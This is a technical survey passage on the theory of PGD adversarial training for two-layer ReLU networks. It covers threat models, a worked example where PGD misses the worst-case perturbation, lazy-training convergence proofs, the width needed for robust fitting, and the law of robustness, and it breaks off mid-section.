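# Robust generalisation in two-layer ReLU networks under PGD adversarial training: width, samples and learned features

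## Adversarial training, two-layer networks and robust generalisation

Adversarial training trains a neural network to be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, on unaltered training data. Adversarial training first alters each training input to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs, and repeats both steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version in general use, which searches for the alterations with projected gradient descent (PGD).

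Much of the theory concerns networks with a single hidden layer, rather than the deeper image classifiers used in experiments, because mathematicians can analyse gradient descent on them in detail. The theorems support conflicting advice about width. Some require a wide hidden layer for robustness, and some link extra width to fragility. In others, robustness depends on what the hidden neurons learn rather than how many there are. The theorems also differ in the perturbations they allow and in whether they cover training data or new data, so part of the conflict comes from differing definitions.

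### The network and the allowed perturbations

A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x + bᵣ), with r running from 1 to m.

The input x has d coordinates, and the network has m hidden neurons, where m is the width. Neuron r takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and adds a bias bᵣ. If the result is positive, the neuron is active at x and outputs that result; otherwise it outputs zero. The output layer sums the neurons' outputs with weights aᵣ to give f(x). Labels y are +1 or −1, and the prediction is the sign of f(x), so it is correct when y·f(x) is positive.

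In many proofs, only part of this network is trained. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, fix the aᵣ and bᵣ at random initial values and train only the hidden weights wᵣ, which make up md of the network's m(d + 2) parameters. Overparameterisation means having more parameters than fitting the training data requires, so any claim about it must be clear about which parameters are counted.

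A threat model is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. In an l-infinity ball of radius ε, each coordinate of the input moves by at most ε. In an l2 ball of radius ρ, the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most ρ. The longest perturbations in the l-infinity ball move all d coordinates by ε and have length ε√d, so this ball lies inside the l2 ball of radius ε√d. A network that withstands every perturbation in that l2 ball therefore also withstands every perturbation in the l-infinity ball.

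The factor √d is large for images. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has d = 784, so the smallest l2 ball containing the usual l-infinity ball of radius 0.3 has radius 8.4. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has d = 3,072, so an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 requires an l2 ball of radius about 1.74. Conversely, an l2 guarantee of radius ρ yields an l-infinity guarantee of radius ρ/√d, unless the proof uses more than the inclusion of one ball in the other.

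### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of training as

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, S for the allowed perturbations, and E for the average over the distribution of inputs and labels. The inner maximisation is the attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the objective is close to zero, then on all but a small share of inputs the network is safe against every attack in S, including attacks not yet invented.

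The full distribution is unknown, so training replaces the expectation E with the average over n samples. Robust training error is the share of those samples that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation, and robust test error is the same share on fresh samples. Robust generalisation means low robust test error, which zero robust training error does not guarantee.

### The PGD attack and the weight update

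For an l-infinity ball of radius ε around an input x, PGD runs as follows.

1. Pick a starting point uniformly at random in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Keep only the sign of each coordinate, and move each coordinate by a fixed step s in the direction of its sign. A coordinate with zero gradient stays where it is.
3. Project back into the ball: if a coordinate has moved more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest permitted value.
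4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In a two-layer network, the gradient of f with respect to the input is the sum of aᵣwᵣ over the active neurons.

On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 with 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, where pixels run from 0 to 255, they trained with ε = 8 and 7 steps of 2. A coordinate can therefore move at most 0.4 across a ball 0.6 wide on MNIST, and at most 14 across a ball 16 wide on CIFAR-10, so a run that starts near one face cannot reach the opposite face. They used one run per input in each pass over the training data, because the next pass draws a new starting point.

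The outer update then takes the attacked inputs x̃ᵢ and makes an ordinary gradient step on the weights:

θ ← θ − η · (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ), with the gradient taken in θ and η as the learning rate.

The attacked inputs depend on θ, but the update treats them as constants. In practice each step uses a random batch of samples instead of all n.

Mądry and colleagues justified the update with Danskin's theorem. Let φ(θ) = max over δ of g(θ, δ). If g is smooth in θ and a single δ attains the maximum, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of g at that δ. They acknowledged that these conditions fail here, because ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD returns only an approximate maximiser, but relied on the observation that the training loss under attack still fell steadily. They also claimed, incorrectly, that a step against the gradient at any exact maximiser lowers φ as long as the gradient is not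 zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that such a step can increase the robust loss.

When several attacks tie for the worst, a gradient step computed from one of them can increase the worst-case loss. For example, let g(θ, δ) = δθ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = max_δ g(θ, δ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains the maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a descent step of size η moves θ to −η, which raises φ from 0 to η.

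### A worked example

Take a network with two hidden neurons and no biases,

f(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, 3x₂),

and the input x = (1, −0.2) with label +1. The network classifies it correctly, with f = 1. Let the threat model be the l-infinity ball of radius 0.5, so that x₁ ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from −0.7 to 0.3. For the loss take log(1 + exp(−y·f)), which rises as f falls.

Suppose PGD starts at x, as Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021) write the attack in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*. The second neuron's input is 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6, so the neuron is inactive and the gradient of f is (1, 0). PGD therefore lowers x₁ and does not change x₂. With steps of 0.1, it reaches x₁ = 0.5 after five steps, and the projection then keeps it there. The attack ends at (0.5, −0.2), with f = 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. The network still classifies this point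 correctly, so by this test it is robust at x.

It is not. The true worst case is (0.5, 0.3), also inside the ball, where f = 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, the loss is 0.91 and the prediction is wrong. Extra steps would not have found this point, because f has zero slope in x₂ wherever x₂ is negative.

A uniform random start helps only when it puts x₂ above zero, which happens 30% of the time because x₂ ranges from −0.7 to 0.3. The second neuron is then active, and PGD pushes x₂ up to 0.3. The other 70% of runs stop at f = 0.5. Twenty independent restarts would all miss the worst case with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, but training normally runs PGD only once per input in each pass over the data.

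The missed attack also affects the weight update. At (0.5, −0.2) the second neuron is inactive, so the loss also has zero gradient in that neuron's weights, and the update changes only the first neuron. At (0.5, 0.3) the update would have lowered the coefficient 3. With the rest of the network unchanged, the input becomes robust once that coefficient drops below 5/3. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns more generally that the gradient for the outer update can be misleading when the solution to the inner problem is far from optimal, and notes that in practice people stop the inner search early.

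The choice of norm matters even in two dimensions. Within the l2 ball of radius 0.5 around the same x, the lowest value of f is 1.6 − 0.5√10, or about 0.02. So the network is barely robust at x against l2 perturbations of size 0.5, but not robust against l-infinity perturbations of the same size.

### Four separate questions

Somebody who reports that adversarial training works may mean any of four things, and a proof of one does not supply the others.

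The existence question is whether any setting of the weights gives a network of width m low robust error, regardless of how those weights might be found. In the example, such a setting exists, because changing the coefficient from 3 to 1 makes the network robust at x. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, treated existence separately from convergence, and Zhang and colleagues also proved existence as a separate theorem.

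The existence of such weights does not guarantee that optimisation will find them during training. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) model training as a game in which the classifier and attacker take turns playing their best responses. Even with a linear classifier, play may never settle, although the game has a unique pure-strategy equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. The players optimise fully at each turn instead of taking small gradient steps, so the result does not show that the usual algorithm fails.

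Third, the loss under PGD, as under any attack algorithm, can be lower than the worst-case loss but never higher. In the example, the two losses were 0.47 and 0.91. This gap limits what some convergence theorems establish. Gao and colleagues prove that the training loss under the attack used in training ends up within a small tolerance of the best worst-case loss available near the starting weights. Their definition of an attack includes the one that returns x unchanged. For that attack, the theorem guarantees only an ordinary fit to the data, so a claim about robustness needs a strong attack.

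The experimental evidence on PGD's strength is good but not conclusive. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found many distinct local maxima with similar loss values and no extreme outliers. They concluded that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients, though isolated higher maxima might exist. Stronger PGD settings did lower measured accuracy, from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts for their MNIST network, and from 50.0% with 7 steps to 45.8% with 20 for their CIFAR-10 network. Using a weak attack in training reduced robustness far more. CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step attacks correctly classified over 90% of images attacked that way, but 0.0% of images attacked with PGD. All of these networks were convolutional, so the loss values need not be similar in a narrow two-layer network,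 and in the worked example the PGD runs end at two quite different values.

There is little theory on the PGD attack itself. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) proved what they believe to be the first convergence guarantee for PGD on two-layer networks. It applies to l2 perturbations and to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope c instead of setting them to zero. It also requires the attack to maximise a different loss, the usual one reflected about the origin, which is a lower bound on the classification error instead of an upper bound. In the worked example, leaky ReLU alone would let PGD from x reach the worst case, because the slope of f in x₂ would start at −3c instead of zero and a sign step depends only on the slope's sign. The guarantee covers only attacks that make the network wrong by a sufficient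 margin. With the hidden weights scaled to unit norm, that margin must be at least 2ρ(1 − c)κ√m, where κ is the size of each output weight.

The last question is whether robustness on the training samples carries over to fresh data. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues bound only the training loss. Mianjy and Arora bound an error on fresh data for any width, but they count only mistakes beyond their margin and assume that a linear classifier can separate the classes by more than the attack radius. In practice, robust test error can rise as training continues, even while robust training error keeps falling. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, list this effect, called robust overfitting, among the pathologies of min-max training.

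### Lazy training and feature learning

A wide network can fit its data in two quite different ways, depending on how far the hidden weights travel from their random starting values. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, made the distinction precise by comparing the network with its linearisation at the starting weights w⁰,

f̄(w, x) = f(w⁰, x) + ∇f(w⁰, x)·(w − w⁰), with the gradient taken in w.

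This model is linear in the weights, though not in the input. The network and its linearisation always stay close at the start of training. Training is lazy if they remain close until it ends.

When only the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network are trained, linearising the network around its random initialisation fixes which neurons are active on each input. Training can then only reweight features set at initialisation, so the linearised network is a kernel method, a linear model that uses its features only through a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. As the width tends to infinity, this measure becomes the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden weights turn towards directions present in the data, so the features change during training.

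Wide networks often train lazily, but whether they do also depends on the factor α that multiplies the sum over neurons. To change the output by a fixed amount, m neurons moving in concert must each change by about 1/(αm). With α = 1/√m, this change is about 1/√m, which vanishes as the network widens, while with α = 1/m it does not shrink. Chizat and colleagues bound a quantity that forces training to be lazy when it is small. For neurons with random starting values and zero average output, the bound is of order 1/√m + 1/(αm). Both terms vanish as m grows if α = 1/√m. If α = 1/m, the second term stays at 1 and the network approaches the mean-field limit, in which neurons keep moving.

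Large initial weights also produce lazy training if the initial output stays small, because doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by four, as quadrupling α would. Chizat and colleagues kept the initial output small by pairing neurons whose outputs cancel at the start.

Their proofs assume smooth neurons, but their experiments used ReLU. They generated data from a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons and trained a wider "student" on it with the square loss and no adversarial attack. In two dimensions, with 20 neurons and 15 samples, the student's neurons lined up with the teacher's when the initial weights were small, but barely moved when the initial weights were large, even though the student still fit the samples. With 50 neurons, 1,000 samples and 100 dimensions, test loss rose with the size of the initial weights. When they varied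 the width instead, wide networks generalised poorly under the 1/√m scaling, but their test loss stayed near zero under 1/m.

Convergence proofs for adversarial training tend to use lazy scalings. Gao and colleagues use 1/√m with hidden weights of ordinary size. Zhang and colleagues draw output weights of size m^(−1/3) and hidden weights with variance 1/m, which together amount to α = m^(−5/6). This lies between 1/√m and 1/m. Because αm still grows with the width, though only as m^(1/6), the hidden weights stay close to their initial values once the network is wide enough.

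## The view that enough width lets adversarial training fit the data robustly

Mądry et al. found experimentally that adversarial training brought wide networks to a small training loss under attack. Gao et al. and Zhang et al. explain this by showing that a wide enough network stays close to a linear model throughout adversarial training, which is known as lazy training. A linear model's loss is convex in its weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Width matters because many neurons together can change the output a lot even if each neuron's weights change only a little.

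### Convergence near the starting weights

Both proofs compare the trained network with a reference network whose weights W* lie close to the random starting weights W⁰. Gao and colleagues take a neighbourhood of W⁰, whose size depends on a number R, and let W* be the weights in it with the lowest worst-case training loss. They prove that at some step of training, the loss under the training attack is at most the worst-case loss of W* plus a tolerance τ. (Both papers write ε for τ, but here ε remains the l-infinity radius.)

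The argument holds even if the attack is weak or its output jumps as the weights change. Fix the points x̃ᵢ that the attack returns at some step. The reference network's loss on them cannot exceed its worst-case loss, because they lie inside the allowed balls. If the current network's loss on the same points is higher by more than τ, near-linearity ensures that a small gradient step brings the weights closer to W*. The distance to W* cannot shrink forever, so the current network's loss must eventually come within τ of the reference network's. Latorre and colleagues showed that a single step can raise the robust loss, but the argument relies on the distance to W* instead.

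For ReLU networks, Gao and colleagues need a step that ordinary adversarial training lacks. After every update, they project the weights to keep each trained layer within R/√m of its initial value. This is separate from the projection in PGD, which acts on the input. Their theorem covers networks with H trained layers and requires a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, and at least of order d². The case H = 1 is a two-layer ReLU network that receives its input through a fixed random matrix.

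For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, whose slope changes gradually, the proof drops the projection and requires a width of only order R⁴/τ². ReLU does not qualify, because its slope jumps at zero. In the smooth case, weights that moved far from W⁰ would also have moved away from W*, which can happen only after the loss has come within τ.

With R = 10 and τ = 0.1, R⁴/τ² is one million. The larger demand on width comes from R, because the best network in a small neighbourhood may not be robust at all, and a larger neighbourhood requires a wider network. For the quadratic ReLU activation, max(0, z)², Gao and colleagues calculate that reaching a training loss of τ under attack takes a width of order (1/τ)^(d+1), times a logarithm and a constant that depends on the data and the perturbations. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, and τ = 0.1, the factor (1/τ)^(d+1) alone is 10^3,073.

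The dimension enters the exponent because the proof has to turn a bound on average error into a bound on worst-case error. A known result on random features gives a network whose mean squared distance from a robust target function is small, but an attacker looks for the exceptional point where the distance is large. If two functions with bounded slopes differ by τ at one point, they differ by a similar amount throughout a surrounding region whose radius is proportional to τ. On the unit sphere in d dimensions, that region's share of the surface shrinks like τ^(d−1), and squaring the difference contributes another τ². The mean squared error must therefore fall to about τ^(d+1) to rule out a difference of τ at any point.

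### A width polynomial in the input dimension

Zhang and colleagues removed d from the exponent, using ordinary ReLU and without projecting the weights. They scale all inputs to unit length, and the attacker may move an input by at most ρ in the l2 norm while staying on the unit sphere. The loss, such as the absolute error |f(x) − y|, is convex in the network's output, changes no faster than the output does, and equals zero when the output matches the label.

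Let δ now stand for the smallest distance between any two training inputs. The theorem assumes a positive number γ with

γ ≤ δ(δ − 2ρ).

This requires δ > 2ρ, so the balls around different training inputs cannot touch. The theorem then gives a sufficient width of

m ≥ poly(d, (n/τ)^(1/γ)),

where poly stands for some fixed polynomial. At any such width, and for all but an exponentially small share of random starts, adversarial training reaches a loss of at most τ under its own attack at some step. The number of steps is also polynomial in (n/τ)^(1/γ).

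With absolute error and labels of ±1, every misclassified input has a loss of at least 1. An average loss of 0.1 therefore allows the attack to succeed on up to 10% of the training samples. The attack is guaranteed to fail on every training sample only if τ is below 1/n.

### Near-linearity on every possible input

The proof replaces the network f with what Zhang and colleagues call a pseudo-network,

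g(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ (wᵣ − wᵣ⁰)·x · 1[wᵣ⁰·x + bᵣ ≥ 0].

The last factor is 1 if neuron r was active on x at the start of training and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the linearisation of f around the starting weights, leaving out the starting output because it is small.

The two functions differ mainly because some neurons switch on or off as their weights move. If each neuron's weights move by at most R/m^(2/3), a neuron can switch only if its initial input was within R/m^(2/3) of zero. That input is Gaussian with standard deviation √(2/m), so the probability is of order R/m^(1/6), and about R·m^(5/6) of the m neurons switch. The output weights have size m^(−1/3), so each switch changes the output by at most about R/m, and all the switches together change it by at most about R²/m^(1/6).

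This error vanishes as the network widens, but the network can still learn. If all m neurons move together, each contributes up to R/m, for a total change of up to R.

Proofs for ordinary training need the approximation to hold only at the n training inputs, but in adversarial training it must hold at every input the attacker could choose, because the attacker chooses after seeing the weights. Zhang and colleagues cover the input space with a fine grid of about exp(d log m) points and add up the failure probabilities. Earlier bounds on the failure probability at a single point would have required m to grow exponentially in d. They improve that bound to exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))), so a width of roughly d³ is enough for this step, or 2.9×10¹⁰ for CIFAR-10. They then show that neither f nor g changes much between neighbouring grid points.

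### Adversarial training as online gradient descent

In online learning, a learner picks weights in each round, an opponent then picks a loss function, and the learner incurs the resulting loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of fixed weights chosen with hindsight. Gao and colleagues first connected this setting to adversarial training, where the attack acts as the opponent. The attacked inputs at step t define a loss Lₜ, and the learner takes one gradient step on it.

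The regret bound follows from expanding the squared distance to the reference weights after one step,

‖W⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − W*‖² = ‖W⁽ᵗ⁾ − W*‖² − 2η ∇ₜ·(W⁽ᵗ⁾ − W*) + η²‖∇ₜ‖²,

where η is the learning rate and ∇ₜ the gradient of Lₜ. If Lₜ is convex, the inner product ∇ₜ·(W⁽ᵗ⁾ − W*) is at least Lₜ(W⁽ᵗ⁾) − Lₜ(W*). Summing over T steps cancels the intermediate distances and gives

average of Lₜ(W⁽ᵗ⁾) − Lₜ(W*) ≤ ‖W⁰ − W*‖²/(2ηT) + (η/2)·max ‖∇ₜ‖².

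In Zhang and colleagues' scaling, the squared distance from W⁰ to W* is at most R²/m^(1/3), and the squared gradient is at most m^(1/3). With η = τ/m^(1/3) and T = R²/τ², each term on the right equals τ/2, so the average excess loss is at most τ. The real network is only approximately linear, which adds an error that shrinks with width. Since Lₜ(W*) never exceeds the worst-case loss of W*, the average training loss under attack is at most that worst-case loss plus a small error. At least one step has a loss no higher than the average, but it may not be the last step.

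The weights also have to stay where the linear approximation is accurate. Each neuron's gradient is at most m^(−1/3), so over T steps the neuron moves at most ηT/m^(1/3), which equals R²/(τm^(2/3)). The proof requires this distance to be below m^(−5/8), which holds once m exceeds (R²/τ)²⁴. The proof therefore doesn't have to project the weights, but the width it requires grows as a very high power of R²/τ.

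### A robust network close to the start

The remaining task is to find a W* near W⁰ whose worst-case loss is small. Zhang and colleagues begin with a function that stores the training set,

f*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x),

where q is a polynomial in one variable. It should be close to 1 when x lies within ρ of xᵢ, and close to 0 when x is at least δ − ρ away. If x is an attacked version of the training input xⱼ, the term for xⱼ then contributes about yⱼ, and the other terms contribute almost nothing. Each term has an error of at most τ/(3n), so the total error is at most τ/3.

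For unit vectors, the squared distance between u and v is 2 − 2u·v, so q must be close to 1 when the inner product is at least 1 − ρ²/2, and close to 0 when it is at most 1 − (δ − ρ)²/2. The gap between these thresholds is δ(δ − 2ρ)/2, which explains the definition of γ. With δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, the polynomial must rise from about 0 to about 1 as the inner product goes from 0.899 to 0.999.

A polynomial needs a high degree to rise that steeply. Zhang and colleagues use degree D = (24/γ)·ln(48n/τ), with coefficients of size up to about 2^(6D)/γ. Because D is proportional to ln(n/τ)/γ, any fixed power of 2^D is a power of about (n/τ)^(1/γ), which gives the exponent in the theorem. Eremenko and Yuditskii had already proved a nearly matching lower bound on the degree, so a much lower degree is impossible.

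Zhang and colleagues build f* from neurons using a result of Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang that a polynomial in xᵢ·x equals, up to a small error, an average over random neurons of each neuron's on-off state times a bounded coefficient. They split the m neurons into n groups and use each group to reproduce the term for one training input. All inputs have 1/2 as their last coordinate, and the construction changes only the weight on that coordinate, so each active neuron in the pseudo-network adds a constant to the output. The weights on the other coordinates stay random, so the reference network gets its robustness from many random features, without feature learning.

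The pseudo-network adds another error of at most τ/3, and moving from it to the real ReLU network adds an error of order R²/m^(1/6). For large m, the total error is below τ at every allowed perturbation of every training input.

### How large the sufficient width is

With δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, γ can be as large as 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and τ = 0.1, the expression (n/τ)^(1/γ) is 500,000⁵, or about 3×10²⁸. The theorem's width is an unspecified polynomial in this number and d. The next table shows how the expression depends on the distances, with n and τ unchanged.

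| Smallest distance δ | Attack radius ρ | γ | (n/τ)^(1/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 0.05 | 1.38 | 1.4×10⁴ |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 6×10²² |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3×10²⁸ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 10³⁸ |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10¹¹⁴ |

The distance in the top row, 1.22, is typical of random points in high dimension, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to consider their assumption mild. At δ = 0.5, the expression is 6×10²² even with an attack radius of zero, and a radius of 0.05 multiplies it by a further 500,000. Convergence proofs for ordinary training need a width only polynomial in 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not reduce to a polynomial one as ρ approaches zero, and they leave the exponential dependence on 1/γ as an open problem.

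The polynomial is also large. One condition in the proof is that m be at least of order n⁸, which is 4×10³⁷ for 50,000 samples. The construction of f* requires a far larger width. With γ = 0.2, the degree D is about 2,040, and the proof as written takes a width that grows at least like 2^(12D), or about 10^7,400. These bounds are crude, and much narrower networks may well suffice. The theorem establishes how the width can scale when γ is fixed, but the widths it covers are far beyond those of any practical network.

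### The separation condition for l-infinity attacks

Zhang and colleagues state in the published version that they treat only l2 perturbations "for theoretical simplicity". The result still applies to an l-infinity attack if the l2 ball contains the l-infinity ball, which requires a radius of at least ε√d before rescaling. On CIFAR-10 images with pixels from 0 to 1, ε is usually 8/255.

Scaling the images to unit length removes the factor √d. An image with root-mean-square pixel value q has length q√d, so dividing by its length turns the radius into

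ρ ≈ ε√d/(q√d) = ε/q.

At q = 0.5 this gives ρ ≈ 0.063, close to the 1/20 that Zhang and colleagues regard as the usual maximum in practice. The condition δ > 2ρ then requires any two rescaled images to be more than 0.126 apart. If δ is 0.5, γ drops to 0.187 and the expression in the table rises to about 3×10³⁰.

Dark images make the condition harder to meet. At q = 0.1 the radius is about 0.3, and the theorem uses a single ρ for the whole training set. For two equally bright images, δ > 2ρ requires their root-mean-square pixel difference to exceed 2ε, or 16/255. Yet their l-infinity balls are disjoint if even one pixel differs by more than 16/255. The l2 condition therefore excludes many pairs of images whose l-infinity balls do not overlap.

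The condition also doesn't depend on labels, so two nearly identical images of the same class make δ almost zero, even though confusing them would not cause a misclassification. Zhang and colleagues took 500 random CIFAR-10 training images, measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the training set, and judged that all but "probably a very small fraction" are well separated. They suggest leaving the exceptions out of training and counting them as errors.

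### Robust only against the training attack, on the training data

The reference network has a small worst-case loss, but the trained network has a small loss only under the attack used in training. Zhang and colleagues' theorem guarantees robustness on the training set if that attack always finds the worst perturbation, but neither they nor Gao and colleagues show that PGD comes close to doing so.

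The theorem also cannot imply low robust test error, because its assumptions do not connect labels to inputs. It holds even for random labels, which no network can predict on fresh data. The reference network f* stores the training samples, and its output is close to zero on any input further than δ − ρ from every training input. Training may find a different network that generalises better, but the proof does not ensure this, and separate theoretical work holds that lazily trained networks are vulnerable to small perturbations. Width does help fit the training set, and Gao and colleagues also argue from capacity that robust fitting needs larger models than ordinary fitting.

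### Two answers to the weakness of PGD

Mianjy and Arora's convergence guarantee for PGD, on two-layer leaky-ReLU networks under l2 attack, depends on changing the loss that the attack maximises. The usual logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y·f(x) is positive when the network is correct. Reflecting this loss about the origin gives −log(1 + e^z). At z = 5, where the network is confidently correct, the slope has magnitude 0.007 under the usual loss and 0.993 under the reflected loss. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient therefore barely moves under the usual loss but takes full-sized steps under the reflected one. The change makes no difference to an l-infinity attack that uses only the sign of the gradient.

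Their result holds at any width, so it does not support the view that robustness needs a wide network. The linear classifier they assume exists would itself be robust, so the theorem shows that adversarial training can succeed on data for which a hidden layer is unnecessary. Under the guarantee, an attack counts only if it fools the network by a margin of at least 2ρ(1 − c)κ√m, where κ is the size of the output weights and m is the width. This threshold is 2ρ(1 − c) at every width if κ = 1/√m, but grows like √m if κ is fixed.

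Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, remove PGD and work directly with l-infinity balls. They build on Pilanci and Ergen's reformulation of ordinary training. A hidden neuron has only finitely many on-off patterns on n training inputs. Once its pattern is fixed, its output is linear in its weights, so training becomes a convex problem with one group of variables for each pattern and constraints that keep each neuron consistent with its pattern. With a convex loss and a penalty on the size of the weights, this problem has the same minimum as the original, and a network with at most n + 1 hidden neurons attains it. For 50,000 samples that is at most 50,001 neurons, but this bound is for training without an attack.

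For adversarial training, Bai and colleagues require each neuron to keep its on-off state throughout every ball. For a neuron with weights v and no bias, this means

|v·xₖ| ≥ ε‖v‖₁ for every training input xₖ,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. An l-infinity perturbation of size ε can change v·x by at most ε‖v‖₁, so it cannot switch the neuron. The network is then linear inside each ball, and the worst perturbation has a simple formula: each coordinate moves by ε in the direction that hurts most. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f), and for binary cross-entropy, the whole min-max problem becomes a single convex minimisation.

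The resulting network has a worst-case guarantee on its training data against every attack in the ball, but the constraint rules out many robust networks. In the two-neuron example, changing the coefficient from 3 to 1 made the network robust at x = (1, −0.2) against perturbations of size 0.5. The repaired network still violates the constraint, because |−0.2| is less than 0.5 and the second neuron therefore switches on inside the ball. Only a network in which that neuron has no weight would satisfy the constraint. The convex problem therefore gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable robust training loss, and the bound can be loose.

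The number of patterns is also a practical obstacle. For data of rank r it can reach 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r even without an attack, and perturbing the data can only add more. Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random and solve the smaller problem. Sampling can worsen the loss, but the robustness guarantee still holds because the sampled neurons obey the same constraint. Under their theorem, sampling about a million patterns for 50,000 inputs gives 90% confidence that one more random pattern has at most a 10% chance of lowering the loss. The theorem does not bound the distance to the true optimum.

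Bai and colleagues ran a test without attacks on 40 random points in two dimensions, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 11,239 patterns. They tried between 4 and 2,048 patterns, repeating each setting 15 times, and found that using more than 128 patterns improved training loss only slightly.

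## The view that robustness requires many neurons

Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives a width at which robust fitting succeeds, but a much narrower network might succeed too. Lower bounds limit how narrow it can be. The best known is the law of robustness, which relates width to the steepness of any network that fits noisy labels. Other bounds show at least how many neurons or parameters a network needs to classify every point in a ball around each training sample correctly, or to resist attacks on new inputs.

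### The law of robustness

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change, with input change in the l2 norm. Draw n inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions and give each a random label of +1 or −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, every two-layer network of width m that fits these labels has

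L ≥ c√(n/m)

for some constant c, however large its weights. A Lipschitz constant of order 1 would then take about one neuron per sample. Fitting the labels with no limit on L can take far fewer neurons in high dimension.

With n = 50,000 samples, √(n/m) is 10 for m = 500 neurons and 1 for m = 50,000. If the output at a training input is exactly 1, it cannot reach zero within a distance of 1/L, so the guaranteed l2 radius of robustness is 0.1 for L = 10 and 1 for L = 1. For comparison, random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.41 apart. A large L weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that an attack succeeds at any given sample, because L depends only on where the function is steepest on the sphere.

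### The covering argument and its need for bounded weights

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a bound for much more general models. If a model has p parameters of at most polynomial size, L is at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has p = m(d + 2), so the bound is of order √(n/m).

The bound applies when a model fits noise. Let σ² be the average variance of the label given the input, which is 1 for random ±1 labels. The best predictor has a mean squared error of σ² on fresh data. A model whose training error is at most σ² − Δ, for some positive Δ, must therefore have fitted some of the noise in its sample.

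Consider first a single function f, chosen before anyone draws the data. On a high-dimensional sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average almost everywhere, with typical deviations of order L/√d. This concentration property is called isoperimetry, and Gaussian data have it too. To fit the noise, these small deviations must line up with the random errors in n independent labels. For L up to about √d, the probability of that is at most about

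exp(−c·nΔ²d/L²).

Training, however, chooses f after seeing the data, so the proof has to rule out every function in the class at once. It lays a fine grid over the possible parameter values, so that every model is close to one at a grid point. If each parameter lies in an interval of length W, the grid has about (W/step)^p points, and adding up the probabilities gives at most

exp(p·log(W/step) − c·nΔ²d/L²).

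This is tiny unless L is at least of order Δ√(nd/p), divided by the square root of the logarithm.

W appears only inside a logarithm, so letting the weights grow as large as any fixed power of n and d barely weakens the bound. If the weights are unbounded, the grid is infinite and the argument fails. For deeper networks with unbounded weights, the law itself fails. Shmalo (2026) recounts in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* that Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks of this kind that fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant far below the law's threshold.

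### Why two-layer kinks cannot cancel

Shmalo, in a preprint dated July 2026, proves the two-layer conjecture for ReLU with no limit on the weights, up to a logarithm. With random labels and a mean squared training error of at most 1/2, the bound is

L ≥ c√(n/(m·log(Cmnd))), for constants c and C.

The proof places the grid over functions instead of weights. A ReLU neuron has a kink along the hyperplane where it switches on. Shmalo rewrites the network as a linear function plus a sum of terms βⱼ·max(0, uⱼ·x − tⱼ), where each uⱼ has unit length and no two terms share a hyperplane. For example, if two neurons with output weights of 10⁶ and −10⁶ switch on along the same hyperplane in the same direction, their kinks merge into one term, and the weights may cancel completely.

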